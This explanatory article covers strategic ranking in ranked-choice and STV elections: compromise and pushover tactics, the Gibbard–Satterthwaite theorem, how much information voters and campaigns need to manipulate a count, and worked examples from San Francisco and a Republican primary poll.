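# Can campaigns exploit voters' uncertainty about polls in ranked elections?

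## How ranked votes are counted and what strategic ranking is

In a ranked election, voters put the candidates in order of preference instead of choosing just one. Officials turn to a ballot's lower choices once its first choice is out of the count. Australia, Ireland and New Zealand hold ranked elections. In the United States, about 50 jurisdictions with some 13 million voters had ranked ballots in November 2023, according to *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting* (Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson, 2024). Alaska is one of them. In November 2026 its voters rejected a repeal for the second time in two years, by 53.5 to 46.5 per cent in the unofficial count (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*).

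Ranked ballots largely free voters from worrying about wasted votes, as supporters often argue, because a vote for an outsider moves to another candidate when the outsider loses. But theorists have proved that every practical rule for ranked ballots sometimes rewards a voter for ranking the candidates in a false order. Using a false order to get a better result is called strategic ranking, as opposed to sincere ranking, which gives the voter's true order. To gain from a false order, a voter has to guess how everyone else will vote, and campaigns, pollsters and data firms can guess better than voters can. Whether they can use that advantage to gain votes depends first on how the count works.

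### The count

Instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, elects one winner. According to the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Information*, officials first count every ballot's first choice, and a candidate with more than half the votes wins. In Alaska's governor's race in November 2026, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins had 50.81 per cent of first choices in the count that Percival reported, so second choices did not affect the result. If no candidate has a majority, the one with the fewest votes is eliminated, and each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next choice marked on it, which is called a transfer. Officials repeat the process until someone has a majority. The sequence in which candidates drop out is called the elimination order.

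In each round, a ballot counts only for its highest-ranked candidate still in the race, and lower rankings have no effect until that candidate is eliminated. Voters may leave candidates unranked. Once every candidate ranked on a ballot has been eliminated, the ballot is "exhausted" (KPBS, 2022) and isn't counted in later rounds. If two candidates tie for last place in Alaska, the director of elections breaks the tie by flipping a coin, drawing a name or drawing straws.

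An electorate of 100 voters is enough to show how this works, and how it can go wrong. Call it Case A.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Right | Centre | Left |
| 32 | Left | Centre | Right |
| 16 | Centre | Left | Right |
| 12 | Centre | Right | Left |

No candidate has a majority, so Centre, which has the fewest first choices with 28, is eliminated. Of those ballots, 16 go to Left and 12 to Right, and Right wins 52 to 48.

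Two older families of rules would give Centre the seat on the same ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the Borda count, which gives a candidate in a three-way race two points for each first place and one for each second place. Centre would get 128 points, Right 92 and Left 80. A Condorcet method elects the candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way contest, if there is one. Centre would beat Right by 60 to 40 and Left by 68 to 32. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no such candidate exists, and Condorcet methods differ in how they choose a winner.

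The single transferable vote (STV) fills several seats at once. A candidate wins a seat on reaching a quota, usually the Droop quota, which is the number of votes divided by one more than the number of seats, plus one. With 100 votes and three seats, the quota is 26, which four candidates cannot all reach. The Irish Times' *Proportional representation* (2024) also explains the quota as a total that too many candidates cannot reach. Votes above the quota are a surplus and transfer to voters' next choices. If a candidate has 36 votes against a quota of 26, then under the version that Deshpande and colleagues analyse, all 36 ballots transfer at a value of 10/36 of a vote each. Under Ireland's *Electoral Act, 1992* (Irish Statute Book, 1992), the returning officer sorts a winner's papers into bundles by next available preference. When nobody reaches the quota, the lowest candidate is eliminated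 and the ballots transfer as they do under IRV.

### Compromise

In Case A, Left's 32 supporters all prefer Centre to Right, but their sincere rankings let Right win. Suppose three of them rank Centre first and Left second. The first count becomes Right 40, Centre 31, Left 29. Left is eliminated, its remaining ballots pass to Centre, and Centre wins by 60 to 40. The three voters have made a compromise by ranking a stronger but less-liked candidate first to stop a worse one. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) uses the same word for voting for the lesser of two evils in ordinary elections.

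Compromise still works when more voters do it than necessary. Two compromisers would only tie Centre with Left for last place, but any number from three to all 32 elects Centre.

The manoeuvre still depends on a guess about transfers. If 19 of Centre's 28 supporters had preferred Left to Right and the other 9 had preferred Right, Left would have beaten Right by 51 to 49 on sincere ballots. The three compromisers would then have elected their second choice instead of their favourite. That result would have been only mildly worse for them, since Right would still have lost.

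### Pushover

Case B differs in a few first choices. Right has 40 supporters, Centre has 31 (17 with Left as second choice, 14 with Right) and Left has 29. Right's and Left's supporters all still put Centre second. This time Left is eliminated first, its ballots pass to Centre, and Centre wins by 60 to 40.

Right's supporters cannot hurt Centre by ranking Centre lower, because Right is never eliminated and so the lower rankings on their ballots are never counted. But Right, who loses to Centre, would beat Left by 54 to 46, so some of them might rank Left first and Right second, hoping that Centre finishes last and is eliminated. Ranking a weak rival first so that it reaches the final round instead of a strong one is called a pushover. Whether it works depends on how many voters do it.

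| Right supporters who put Left first | First count (Right, Centre, Left) | Result if Centre's voters split 17 to Left, 14 to Right | Result if they split 19 to Left, 12 to Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 31, 29 | Centre wins 60–40 | Centre wins 60–40 |
| 1 | 39, 31, 30 | Centre wins 60–40 | Centre wins 60–40 |
| 2 | 38, 31, 31 | Tie for last; Right wins only if Centre loses the draw | Tie for last; if Centre loses the draw, Right and Left tie 50–50 |
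| 3 | 37, 31, 32 | Right wins 51–49 | Left wins 51–49 |
| 4 | 36, 31, 33 | Right and Left tie 50–50 | Left wins 52–48 |
| 5 | 35, 31, 34 | Left wins 51–49 | Left wins 53–47 |

With the 17–14 split, three is the only number of lent votes that is certain to work. The number has to be larger than Centre's lead over Left, which is 2. It also has to be smaller than 4, half of Right's 8-vote margin over Left in a two-way contest, because each lent vote takes one from Right and gives one to Left. If each voter in the example represents a thousand people, the safe range is 2,001 to 3,999 lent votes in an electorate of 100,000. Lending fewer changes nothing, while lending more means Right's own supporters elect Left, the candidate they like least.

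The right-hand column of the table is more worrying. Only two of Centre's voters have a different second choice, a shift that a poll could easily miss, yet no number of lent votes works any more. Lending three votes, which was ideal before, now gives the seat to Left.

The window for a pushover strategy is sometimes wider. By the same arithmetic, the strategy would succeed in Green-Armytage's example in *Voting methods* if anywhere from three to six voters in a hundred used it. Even so, he warns that the information and coordination usually have to be "extremely precise". The conditions for this strategy can occur in real races. Deshpande and colleagues point to a 2020 San Francisco contest whose runner-up would have won if a weaker rival had picked up more votes.

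Writers on voting often discuss pushovers together with IRV's failure of monotonicity, which means that a candidate can lose by gaining first choices. Miller (2012), in *Closeness Matters*, worked out when this can happen in a three-candidate race where every ballot ranks all the candidates. The candidate in last place must have more than a quarter of the first choices and must be someone who would beat the winner in a two-way contest. Case A meets both conditions. If Right's campaign persuades between five and nine of Left's supporters to rank Right first, Left falls to last place and is eliminated. Centre then beats Right, who would have won without the new supporters.

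Case B is a pushover but not a monotonicity failure in Miller's strict sense. Right's supporters move Right down and also move Left above Centre, and that second change eliminates Centre. Miller proved that if no voter ranks the centrist last, moving a losing candidate down the ballot while keeping the other two in their true order can never make that candidate win.

### Burying and leaving candidates unranked

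Burying means ranking a strong rival lower than you really prefer them. It can work under the Borda count and under Condorcet methods, which count every place on the ballot from the start. In one of Green-Armytage's examples, 100 voters rank a right-wing, a centre-left and a left-wing candidate. Of these voters, 49 rank them right, centre-left, left; 24 rank them centre-left, right, left; 24 rank them centre-left, left, right; and 3 rank them left, centre-left, right. The centre-left candidate wins the Borda count with 148 points to the right-wing candidate's 122. If the 49 move the centre-left candidate to last place, that candidate's total falls to 99 and the right-wing candidate wins. Green-Armytage shows that IRV is immune to burying, because it counts the rankings below a voter's favourite only after the favourite has been eliminated, when they can no longer help the favourite win.

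Leaving candidates unranked can be a form of burying under the Borda count or a Condorcet method. In a three-candidate IRV race, the voter who does it gains nothing and may lose a say in the final round, but other people can gain. In the version of Case A where Centre's supporters lean 19 to 9 towards Left, Left wins by 51 to 49. If three of the 19 leave the lower places blank, Left ends with 48 votes and Right wins with 49. A campaign that expects to do badly on transfers therefore has a reason to want its rivals' supporters to rank fewer candidates.

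STV also allows vote management, in which a party spreads its supporters' first choices evenly across its candidates so that one does not build up a surplus while another is eliminated early.

### What a campaign may know that a voter does not

Both compromise and pushover depend on the elimination order and the transfers, which no one knows for certain before the count. A voter trying a pushover in Case B needs to know that Left trails Centre by two points and that Centre's supporters lean to Left by only three. A published poll that reports only first choices gives a rough elimination order but no information about transfers. A voter who decides alone to put Left first also doesn't know how many like-minded people are doing the same, and so cannot tell whether theirs is the third such vote or the fifth.

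A campaign can narrow all of these gaps. It can pay for polls that ask for complete rankings and keep the results private. It can study transfers in earlier elections using the cast vote record, the anonymous file of how each ballot ranked the candidates. Otis, in *Alaska election results show ranked choice voting continues to work well*, recommends that election offices publish these files. Where they do, any voter could study them too, though few will have the time. A campaign may also own or rent a voter file, a database of registered voters with their turnout history and modelled preferences, which would let it message a few thousand people instead of everyone. After months of canvassing, it may also have some idea which supporters will follow an unusual instruction.

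Being able to choose how many people hear the message matters most for a pushover, where too many helpers are as bad as too few. But a campaign that knows more than a voter may still not know enough to choose the right number. The window in Case B is two percentage points wide, and an ordinary poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points on each candidate's share.

### Four things that people confuse

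Complaints about manipulation in ranked elections cover four separate activities, and evidence for one is often a poor guide to the others. Strategic ranking, as the term has been used so far, means that a voter ranks candidates in an order that differs from their real preferences.

A ranking cue is advice from a candidate or party about how to rank the others. Deshpande and colleagues cite five candidates for a council seat in Upper Manhattan who endorsed one another, and Australian parties hand out how-to-vote cards. A voter who has no firm view about the lower places and follows such advice isn't ranking anyone falsely, but the advice can still change the winner. In Case A, suppose Centre asks its supporters to put Left second, and three of the twelve who would have put Right second have no strong opinion and agree. Left then beats Right by 51 to 49. The number of voters who switch doesn't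 have to fall within a narrow range here, because more converts only add to Left's lead.

Strategic nomination happens before anyone votes. Green-Armytage defines it as candidates who will not win entering or leaving a race to change the result to one they prefer. If Left withdraws from Case A, Centre beats Right by 60 to 40, as with the compromise, but every ballot is sincere. Left was a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changed the winner. Alaska's Senate ballot in 2026 listed two candidates named Dan Sullivan, including the Republican incumbent, and Percival reports complaints of confusion and gamesmanship. A shared name can confuse voters under any rule, and the other Sullivan's entry is strategic nomination only if somebody meant it to change the result.

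The last activity is making false claims about the race. Electowiki's *Tactical voting* notes that where voters act on what they expect others to do, campaigns work hard to influence beliefs about who can win. Some false claims produce strategic ranking. In the version of Case A where Left would really beat Right, Centre's campaign could tell Left's supporters that Left has no chance. If three of them believed it and compromised, Centre would win. Other false claims prevent strategic ranking. In the original Case A, Right's campaign has an incentive to tell Left's supporters that Left will comfortably beat Right, because those who believe this will see no need to compromise. Right then wins by 52 to 48, and every ballot in the cast vote record is sincere.

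## What a voter must know to gain from strategic ranking

A false claim about the race works only on voters who cannot check it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out in some detail how much a voter must know to gain from a false ranking. Compromise requires much less knowledge than a pushover strategy.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers any rule that chooses one winner from three or more candidates, lets voters rank them in any order, and allows every candidate to win on some set of ballots. Unless the rule always elects one fixed voter's favourite, there is some set of ballots on which a voter could get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking. IRV, the Borda count and every Condorcet method can all be manipulated in this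 way.

The theorem does not show how often such ballots arise or whether the voter could notice them. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) point out in *Obvious group manipulations in voting* that the theorem does not distinguish false ballots that are easy to recognise from those that depend on detailed information about other voters. In the standard model, the voter also knows everyone else's full preferences, an assumption that Endriss, Obraztsova and colleagues (2016) set out to relax in *Strategic Voting with Incomplete Information*.

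Some rules avoid the theorem's conclusion when voters' preferences are restricted. For instance, if everyone's preferences follow a left–right line, electing the median voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. That restriction doesn't remove the incentive to lie under IRV, because every voter in Case A fits a left–right line and the compromise still works.

### Why computational hardness protects little

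A voter who could gain from a strategic ranking might still take too long to find it. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that, under STV with one winner (which is IRV), deciding whether any ballot would elect a given candidate is NP-hard, even for a voter who knows every other ballot. "NP-hard" means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of candidates grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. According to *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011), only one other common rule, a Condorcet method called ranked pairs, was known to be this hard for a single voter to manipulate. Under the Borda count, a computer can quickly find the best false ballot.

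The difficulty of finding the best strategic ranking comes from the number of candidates. Three candidates can be ranked in 6 ways and four in 24, so a voter who knew the other ballots could run the count once for each order and pick the best result. Ten candidates allow about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can still check easily. Checking every order becomes infeasible at around twenty candidates, which allow more than two billion billion orders. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the problem is hard in some elections. Conitzer and colleagues call complexity a weak barrier to manipulation because later work found manipulations easy to compute on average or in many cases. *Manipulation is Harder with Incomplete Votes* (2015) accepts this view and proves further hardness results for voters with incomplete information.

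Not knowing how others will vote, rather than this kind of computational difficulty, stops an ordinary voter from gaining by ranking strategically.

### False ballots that cannot hurt

Conitzer and colleagues represent a voter's partial knowledge as an information set, which contains every combination of other people's ballots that the voter cannot rule out. The set contains all possible combinations if the voter knows nothing and only the actual one if the voter knows everything. A "dominating manipulation" is a false ballot that gives the voter at least as good a result as the sincere ballot for every combination in the set and a better result for at least one, so a cautious voter would cast it.

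They proved that no such ballot exists for a voter who knows nothing about the other votes under the Borda count, Condorcet methods or, with enough voters, any other rule that awards fixed points for each place. In *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, Reijngoud and Endriss (2012) later found a small gap in the Condorcet result, which can fail when the number of voters is even and the rule treats head-to-head ties strangely.

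These theorems do not cover IRV, but the same argument applies to it. Any false order reverses at least one pair of candidates, say by putting Z above Y when the voter prefers Y. Suppose the other voters' first choices are split evenly between Y and Z. Every other candidate is then eliminated, and this one ballot decides the election, electing Y if it is sincere and Z if it is false. A voter who knows nothing about how others will vote cannot rule out this situation, so any false ballot risks a worse result.

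Partial knowledge rules out some of the dangerous combinations of other voters' ballots. If a voter under plurality voting (one mark, most votes wins) learns the candidates' scores and sees that the favourite is too far behind to win, switching to a stronger candidate carries no risk. For the Borda count, Conitzer and colleagues showed that hiding as few as four pairwise comparisons from each ballot makes it NP-hard to decide whether a dominating manipulation exists, and they suggested that limiting information could therefore deter strategic voting. This result again concerns worst cases with many candidates. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) adds that manipulation under plurality voting stays easy to compute however little the voter knows, and that for several other rules the answer depends on how one defines a successful manipulation.

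### What a poll has to show

Voters mostly learn about each other from polls, so Reijngoud and Endriss modelled different kinds of poll. In their model, a poll covers the whole electorate and has no error. Its publisher may release every ballot, how many voters submitted each ranking, each candidate's score, the overall ranking of candidates, the result of every head-to-head contest, only the winner, or nothing. The voter assumes that nobody else will change their ballot, and ranks candidates insincerely only if doing so might improve the result for them and cannot make it worse. *Does Incomplete Information Reduce Manipulability?* (Veselova 2016) uses the same test.

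Their main result extends the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If a poll lets a voter work out who would win for each ballot they might cast, then every rule that the original theorem covers is open to a safe false ballot. With less informative polls, whether a rule is open to one depends on the rule. The table combines their findings with those of Endriss and colleagues. Veto gives a point to every candidate except the one ranked last. k-approval gives a point to each of a voter's top k candidates, with at least two left out. Copeland and maximin are Condorcet methods that score candidates on their head-to-head contests.

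| What voters learn | Rules open to a safe false ballot | Rules that are immune |
|---|---|---|
| The winner | Plurality, Borda, k-approval, Copeland, maximin | Veto |
| Every candidate's score | All six | None |
| Who wins each head-to-head contest | Borda, Copeland, and maximin with an even number of voters | Plurality and k-approval, in large enough electorates |

The row on the winner differs from the result of Conitzer and colleagues, who thought most rules immune to manipulation by a voter who knows only who is ahead, because the two studies assume different polls. In Conitzer and colleagues' version, the voter learns who leads among the other voters, so a sincere vote might still change the result. Reijngoud and Endriss include the voter's own sincere answer in the poll, so the voter knows exactly which candidate a sincere ballot will elect. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences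 under incomplete information* (2025), which allows several candidates to tie as winners, found that the effect of knowing the winner also depends on the numbers of voters and candidates.

IRV is not among the six rules, but the same test is easy to apply to the two cases. In Case A, Left's supporters learn from the poll that Right will win if they vote sincerely. Right is their last choice, so no ballot can lead to a worse result for them, and ranking Centre first might lead to a better one. Any one of them can therefore compromise safely knowing only who would win.

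In Case B, by contrast, Right's supporters learn that Centre, their second choice, will win, and putting Left first might elect Left, their last choice. Knowing the first-choice totals as well (Right 40, Centre 31, Left 29) doesn't remove this risk, because Left would beat Right if at least 22 of Centre's 31 supporters ranked Left second. One of Right's supporters can safely lend Left a vote only if the poll also shows that Right beats Left by 54 to 46. In a three-candidate race, first-choice and head-to-head totals together are enough to work out the winner for any ballot, so the extended theorem applies in full. A pushover therefore requires a kind of poll that newspapers seldom publish.

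All of this assumes that other voters don't change their rankings. Reijngoud and Endriss also simulated elections in which voters respond to a series of polls, each ranking first their favorite of the two or three leading candidates. In 10,000 simulated elections with 50 voters, five candidates and a Condorcet winner, these responses made both IRV and plurality more likely to elect that winner. The same happens in Case A, where the compromisers elect the candidate who beats each of the others. The simulation made every possible ranking equally likely, which is not true of real electorates, so it is better evidence that polls can help than of how much they help.

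### Weighing the chance of being pivotal

Few voters insist on a ballot that could never hurt them. A voter prepared to take some risk can compare ballots by expected utility, which for any ballot is a sum over all the ways it could be pivotal:

Expected gain = sum of (probability of the event × difference in value between the winner with the ballot and the winner without it)

*The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote in an Instant Runoff Voting Election* (Baltz, 2025) derives the full expression for that probability with any number of candidates. It compares each ballot with staying at home, so the gain from ranking falsely instead of sincerely is the false ballot's sum minus the sincere ballot's.

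He distinguishes direct from indirect pivotality. In direct pivotality, ranking a candidate makes that candidate win. For each possible elimination order, the formula multiplies the order's probability by the chance that the last two candidates are tied or one vote apart, allows for the tie-break, and multiplies by the difference in value between those two. In indirect pivotality, ranking one candidate makes another win by changing who is eliminated along the way. The formula for this case uses the probability of the original elimination order, the chance of a tie or near-tie for last place at some stage, and the probability of each new order that could follow.

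Baltz illustrates indirect pivotality with invented numbers for Alaska's 2022 U.S. House race. A voter considers ranking Chris Bye first, Nick Begich second and Sarah Palin third, and leaving out Mary Peltola. In this example, Bye always loses ties and Palin always wins them.

| | Bye | Begich | Palin | Peltola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter stays at home** | | | | |
| First count | 30,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
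| Second count | out | 60,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Third count | out | out | 120,000 (wins the tie) | 120,000 |
| **Voter ranks Bye first** | | | | |
| First count | 30,001 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Second count | 60,001 | out | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Third count | 60,001 | out | out | 180,000 |

One vote for Bye elects Peltola, the only candidate the voter did not rank. If the ballot was sincere, the voter would have done better by not voting.

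With three candidates, a single vote can matter in three ways under plurality voting, one for each pair that might tie for first place. Under IRV, it can matter in twelve ways. Three are ties in the final round, and the other nine are ties for last place in the first count. Any of three pairs could tie for last, and each tie leads to one of two possible final rounds, depending on who is eliminated. Those two final rounds have four possible combinations of winners, and in three of them the winner depends on who is eliminated.

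The table below covers the tie that matters in Cases A and B, between Left and Centre for last place. It assumes that each voter values their favourite at 10, their second choice at 6 and their last choice at 0. A Left supporter who compromises keeps Centre in the race instead of Left, and a Right supporter who uses the pushover tactic keeps Left in instead of Centre.

| Who would beat Right in the final round | Winner if Left stays in | Winner if Centre stays in | Left supporter's gain from compromise | Right supporter's gain from pushover |
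|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre only | Right | Centre | +6 | +4 |
| Left and Centre | Left | Centre | −4 | −6 |
| Left only | Left | Right | −10 | −10 |
| Neither | Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both voters are sure that Centre would beat Right, so that only the first two rows matter. The compromise is worth making if the chance that Right would beat Left is above 40 per cent, and the pushover is worth making if that chance is above 60 per cent. The pushover also has a risk that the table omits. If Centre drops out anyway, the lent ballot still counts for Left against Right in the final round, while a compromiser's ballot returns to Left.

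One ballot is very unlikely to decide a large election, but the best ballot depends only on the relative likelihood of the different ways it could do so. Voters will find this hard to judge. In Case B, a poll of 1,000 people would reach about 310 of Centre's supporters. If 55 per cent of them preferred Left to Right, the margin of error would run from about 49 to 60 per cent. The safe range for lent votes is nearly four points wide at the lower end and less than half a point wide at the upper end. With four candidates, pollsters would have to measure support for 24 complete orders.

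A voter who guesses correctly can still gain a lot. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures a false ballot by how many extra copies of the voter's sincere ballot would have the same effect. In one example, two extra copies are enough under the Borda count. Under IRV, adding fewer than (n − 5)/4 copies to an electorate of n leaves the winner unchanged, so with 100,005 voters even 24,999 extra copies would not help. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows why somebody might pay for information that few voters could gather themselves.

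More ways to be pivotal need not mean a greater chance of it, since many of the events are individually less likely. Baltz simulated electorates with the same preferences under IRV and plurality voting, some evenly divided and others with a clear front-runner, and found similar pivotal probabilities. He concludes that the two systems may offer similar strategic opportunities. His simulations don't establish this, because a sincere ballot can be pivotal too, and the gain from strategic ranking depends on how often an insincere ballot would do better. His formula also treats comparisons between candidates in different rounds as independent, although a candidate who is well ahead in one round is usually ahead in the next. Eggers and Nowacki used survey data to estimate the gain from strategic voting and found that it was smaller under IRV than under plurality voting. Holliday and colleagues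 trained neural networks to vote strategically on limited information, and the networks had little success under IRV.

### How much information a count needs

De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, studied how much voters must reveal for officials to be certain of the winner. In the best known procedure, officials ask every voter for a first choice. After each elimination, they ask only the eliminated candidate's supporters for their next choice. When k candidates remain, the lowest has at most 1/k of the voters, so few people have to answer again. With 100 voters and five candidates, officials would need at most 100 + 20 + 25 + 33 = 178 answers, compared with 400 if every voter ranked four candidates.

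In general, the information IRV requires grows in proportion to n(log m)² for n voters and m candidates, and de Panafieu and colleagues proved that no procedure can improve on this growth rate in the worst case. The Borda count requires far more, in proportion to nm log m, and plurality requires less, in proportion to n log m. If preferences follow a left–right line, IRV needs no more than plurality, because a transferred ballot can only go to the nearest remaining candidate on either side.

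Someone predicting the winner could use the same shortcut, but someone planning a pushover could not. In the sincere count of Case B, Left drops out first and Centre wins, so officials never look at the second choices of Centre's supporters, which the pushover depends on. De Panafieu and colleagues give an example with five candidates, numbered 0 to 4, in which the highest number drops out each time. The ballots 2, 4, 3, 0, 1 and 2, 0, 1, 3, 4 both count for candidate 2 and then for candidate 0, so the count treats them identically, although a different elimination order could send them to different candidates. A published round-by-round result is therefore less useful to a strategist than a cast vote record.

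Incomplete rankings also make it harder to tell who can still win. *Single Transferable Vote*, a study of incomplete information in single-winner STV, found that determining whether a candidate can still win is easy from first choices alone but NP-complete once voters have reported their top two or more. The calculation is again manageable when there are few candidates.

### Groups that know nothing about other voters

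A lone voter who knows nothing about the others has no safe false ballot under IRV, but a large enough group does. Arribillaga and colleagues consider a group whose members know one another's preferences and nothing about anyone else's votes. They call the group's false ballots an obvious group manipulation if sincere voting could produce a result that every member likes less than anything the false ballots could produce. The term also applies if the false ballots could produce a result that every member likes better than anything sincere voting could produce.

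Suppose that 51 of 100 voters prefer Centre to Right. Twenty-six of them rank Left first, Centre second and Right third, and the other 25 rank Centre first, Right second and Left third. If the remaining 49 voters put Right first, Centre is eliminated, its 25 ballots pass to Right, and Right wins by 74 to 26. But if all 51 put Centre first, Centre has a majority on the first count, whatever the other 49 do.

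Arribillaga and colleagues proved that this is close to the smallest group that can have an obvious manipulation. Their result covers every rule that, like IRV, elects any candidate whom more than half the voters rank first. Under such a rule, no group smaller than half the electorate has an obvious manipulation, and with an odd number of voters the smallest group that can have one is a bare majority. Smaller groups can still gain, as the three compromisers in Case A do, but only if they know something about how the others will vote. Veselova (2023), in slides summarising a comparison of six rules that include STV, reports that when voters have poll information, coalitions can almost always manipulate more often than individuals can.

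## What a better-informed campaign can do in theory

A candidate's supporters are the voters most likely to coordinate their rankings, and the candidate's campaign is most likely to organise them. Deshpande and colleagues asked what a campaign could achieve under IRV and STV if it knew every ballot in advance, and how much of that it could still achieve with only a poll. In their model, the campaign chooses ballots directly, either by bringing in new voters with any rankings it likes or by getting existing voters to rank differently. It looks for the fewest such ballots that would produce the result it wants.

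### The 2020 race in San Francisco's District 7

Their first example is a 2020 race for a seat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's council. After the other candidates had dropped out, Engardio, Melgar and Nguyen remained, with these ballots:

| Highest remaining choice | Ballots | Engardio next | Melgar next | Nguyen next | Nobody next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engardio | 14,119 | – | 5,237 | 3,316 | 5,566 |
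| Melgar | 11,652 | 4,050 | – | 5,708 | 1,894 |
| Nguyen | 10,855 | 2,251 | 6,909 | – | 1,695 |

Nguyen was eliminated next. Melgar received 6,909 of Nguyen's ballots and Engardio 2,251, so Melgar won by 18,561 to 16,370. Engardio needed 2,192 more first choices to win.

Engardio would have needed fewer extra votes to win if they had gone to Nguyen. Nguyen trailed Melgar by 797 votes, so 798 more would have eliminated Melgar instead. Melgar's supporters were much more evenly divided between Engardio and Nguyen than Nguyen's were between Engardio and Melgar, and Engardio would have won the final round by 18,169 to 17,361. Each extra vote for Nguyen would have helped Engardio as much as about 2.7 extra votes for Engardio.

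The 798 votes are new voters who put Nguyen first, perhaps quite sincerely. Nobody in this example changes an existing ballot. Deshpande and colleagues concentrate on added voters because research on campaigns finds that they rarely change anyone's vote but do affect turnout. They remark that a campaign could get the same effect by altering a smaller number of existing ballots, but that depends on whose ballots they are. The same figures give these ranges:

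| What changes | Fewest that elect Engardio | Most that still elect Engardio |
|---|---|---|
| New voters put Engardio first | 2,192 | No limit |
| New voters put Nguyen first | 798 | 1,605 |
| Engardio's own supporters put Nguyen first | 798 | 802 |
| Melgar's supporters with Nguyen second put Nguyen first | 399 | 5,708 (all of them) |
| Nguyen's supporters with Melgar second put Engardio second | 1,096 | 6,909 (all of them) |

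Only the third row is a pushover strategy, and its range includes just five possible numbers of voters, out of more than 14,000 supporters. As in Case B, lent ballots also count for the rival in the final round. The fourth row needs the fewest people, but they would be electing their last choice. No honest argument would persuade them to do that, though a false claim that Nguyen had the better chance of beating Engardio might. The last row is an ordinary ranking cue. It needs more people than the pushover strategy, but Engardio's campaign could have pursued it openly by seeking Nguyen's endorsement.

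### Advice about the lower places

Candidates who endorse one another usually ask supporters to rank them first and their partners next. Deshpande and colleagues proved that when the candidates know all the ballots, such a pact cannot help every member. They count a candidate as helped if the pact raises their vote in any round before they leave the count, even if they still lose. The pact cannot help the member who leaves first, whether by winning a seat or by finishing last, because until then the partners' ballots still count for the partners. For the same reason, a single candidate gains nothing by rearranging the choices supporters rank below them.

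In Case A, Centre is eliminated first. If a pact with Left had sent all 28 of Centre's ballots to Left, Left would have won by 60 to 40, but Centre would have gained no votes. Centre might still be content, since a centrist may well prefer Left to Right. The proof is based only on each candidate's own votes, not on which other candidate they would like to see win, so it is a weaker argument against pacts than it first appears.

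Candidates have more reason to sign a pact when they do not know who will be eliminated first. Left and Centre are only four points apart in Case A, so before the count each could hope to collect the other's ballots. Deshpande and colleagues proved that in some situations like this a pact improves every member's chances, although at least one member will turn out to have gained nothing after the count. No member loses votes by joining, provided that supporters keep the members in the order they already preferred. Under STV the pact can also win its members more seats between them, because fewer ballots pass to outsiders or run out of choices. Better information can make a campaign less willing to cooperate. If Centre's polling clearly showed that Centre would finish last, Centre would have nothing to gain for itself from the pact.

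### Adding voters for a rival who will lose

A campaign that can recruit new voters with any ranking has far more options, but another theorem narrows them down. When there is one seat, the smallest set of added ballots that works never has to rank anyone below the eventual winner, and anyone ranked above the winner will lose anyway. The campaign therefore needs only some combination of first choices for its own candidate and votes for a weak rival who will knock out a stronger one before losing.

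When several seats are being filled, sending votes through a winner is usually wasteful, because surplus ballots transfer at a fraction of their value, while an eliminated candidate's ballots transfer at full value. The one exception is a popular second choice who may face early elimination but win comfortably on transfers if a few added votes keep them in the count. Those added votes then become part of a surplus and can help another candidate.

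One of their STV examples has 100 voters, two seats and a quota of 34. On first choices, A has 30, B 25, C 23 and D 22. D is eliminated, and A and C win the seats. If B's campaign brings out two extra voters for D, C is eliminated instead. Fifteen of C's 23 ballots then go to B, who wins a seat along with A. B would have needed at least six extra votes of its own to do the same. In another example, also with 100 voters and two seats, moving a single ballot from A to D changes both winners.

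The theorem does not establish how often helping a rival is the most efficient strategy. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) applied the approach to real ballots and found such strategies in 11 of 54 New York City elections and in none of 52 in Alaska.

If the campaign is unsure of the ballots, the only new voters certain not to hurt its candidate are those who rank that candidate first. Adding any other kind can backfire, for instance if the campaign's candidate is eliminated before the rival it has been helping. Converting a rival's supporters can also backfire. In Case A, Right loses the seat if it converts five to nine of Left's supporters, but it would win by more if it gained five to nine new voters instead, because Left's and Centre's totals would not change.

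### Testing the strategies on a Republican poll

Deshpande and colleagues then tried their method on a national poll of likely Republican primary voters. FairVote, a group that promotes ranked ballots, and the polling firm WPA Intelligence ran the poll in September 2023, and 801 respondents ranked 13 candidates. When the responses were counted as one IRV election, Donald Trump beat Nikki Haley by 62.3 to 37.7 per cent in the final round. Haley was only fifth in first choices, with 7.7 per cent, and reached the final round on transfers.

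A campaign with good data would have little trouble computing its best strategies. Thirteen candidates can finish in more than six billion orders, and a search without shortcuts would have taken an estimated 1,186 days. The researchers first removed candidates who would be eliminated early no matter how a campaign used a given number of added ballots. That left five candidates, and the search took 21 seconds on a laptop.

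Every leading candidate's most efficient way to win outright was to add first choices for themselves, but they needed many: 12.87 per cent of the poll for Ron DeSantis, 17.75 for Vivek Ramaswamy, 24.8 for Haley and 36.35 for Chris Christie. Spoiler strategies appeared only when the goal was second place. Late in the count, Haley had 11.9 per cent and Christie 10.8, so Christie was eliminated, and most of his ballots went to Haley, raising her to 20.3 per cent. If Christie had overtaken Haley, she would have been eliminated instead, and her ballots would have helped him much less. Ramaswamy could therefore have taken second place by adding 1.25 per cent for Christie, compared with 4.25 per cent for himself. DeSantis needed 2 per cent for Christie and 0.87 per cent for himself, compared with 6.63 per cent if he added ballots only for himself.

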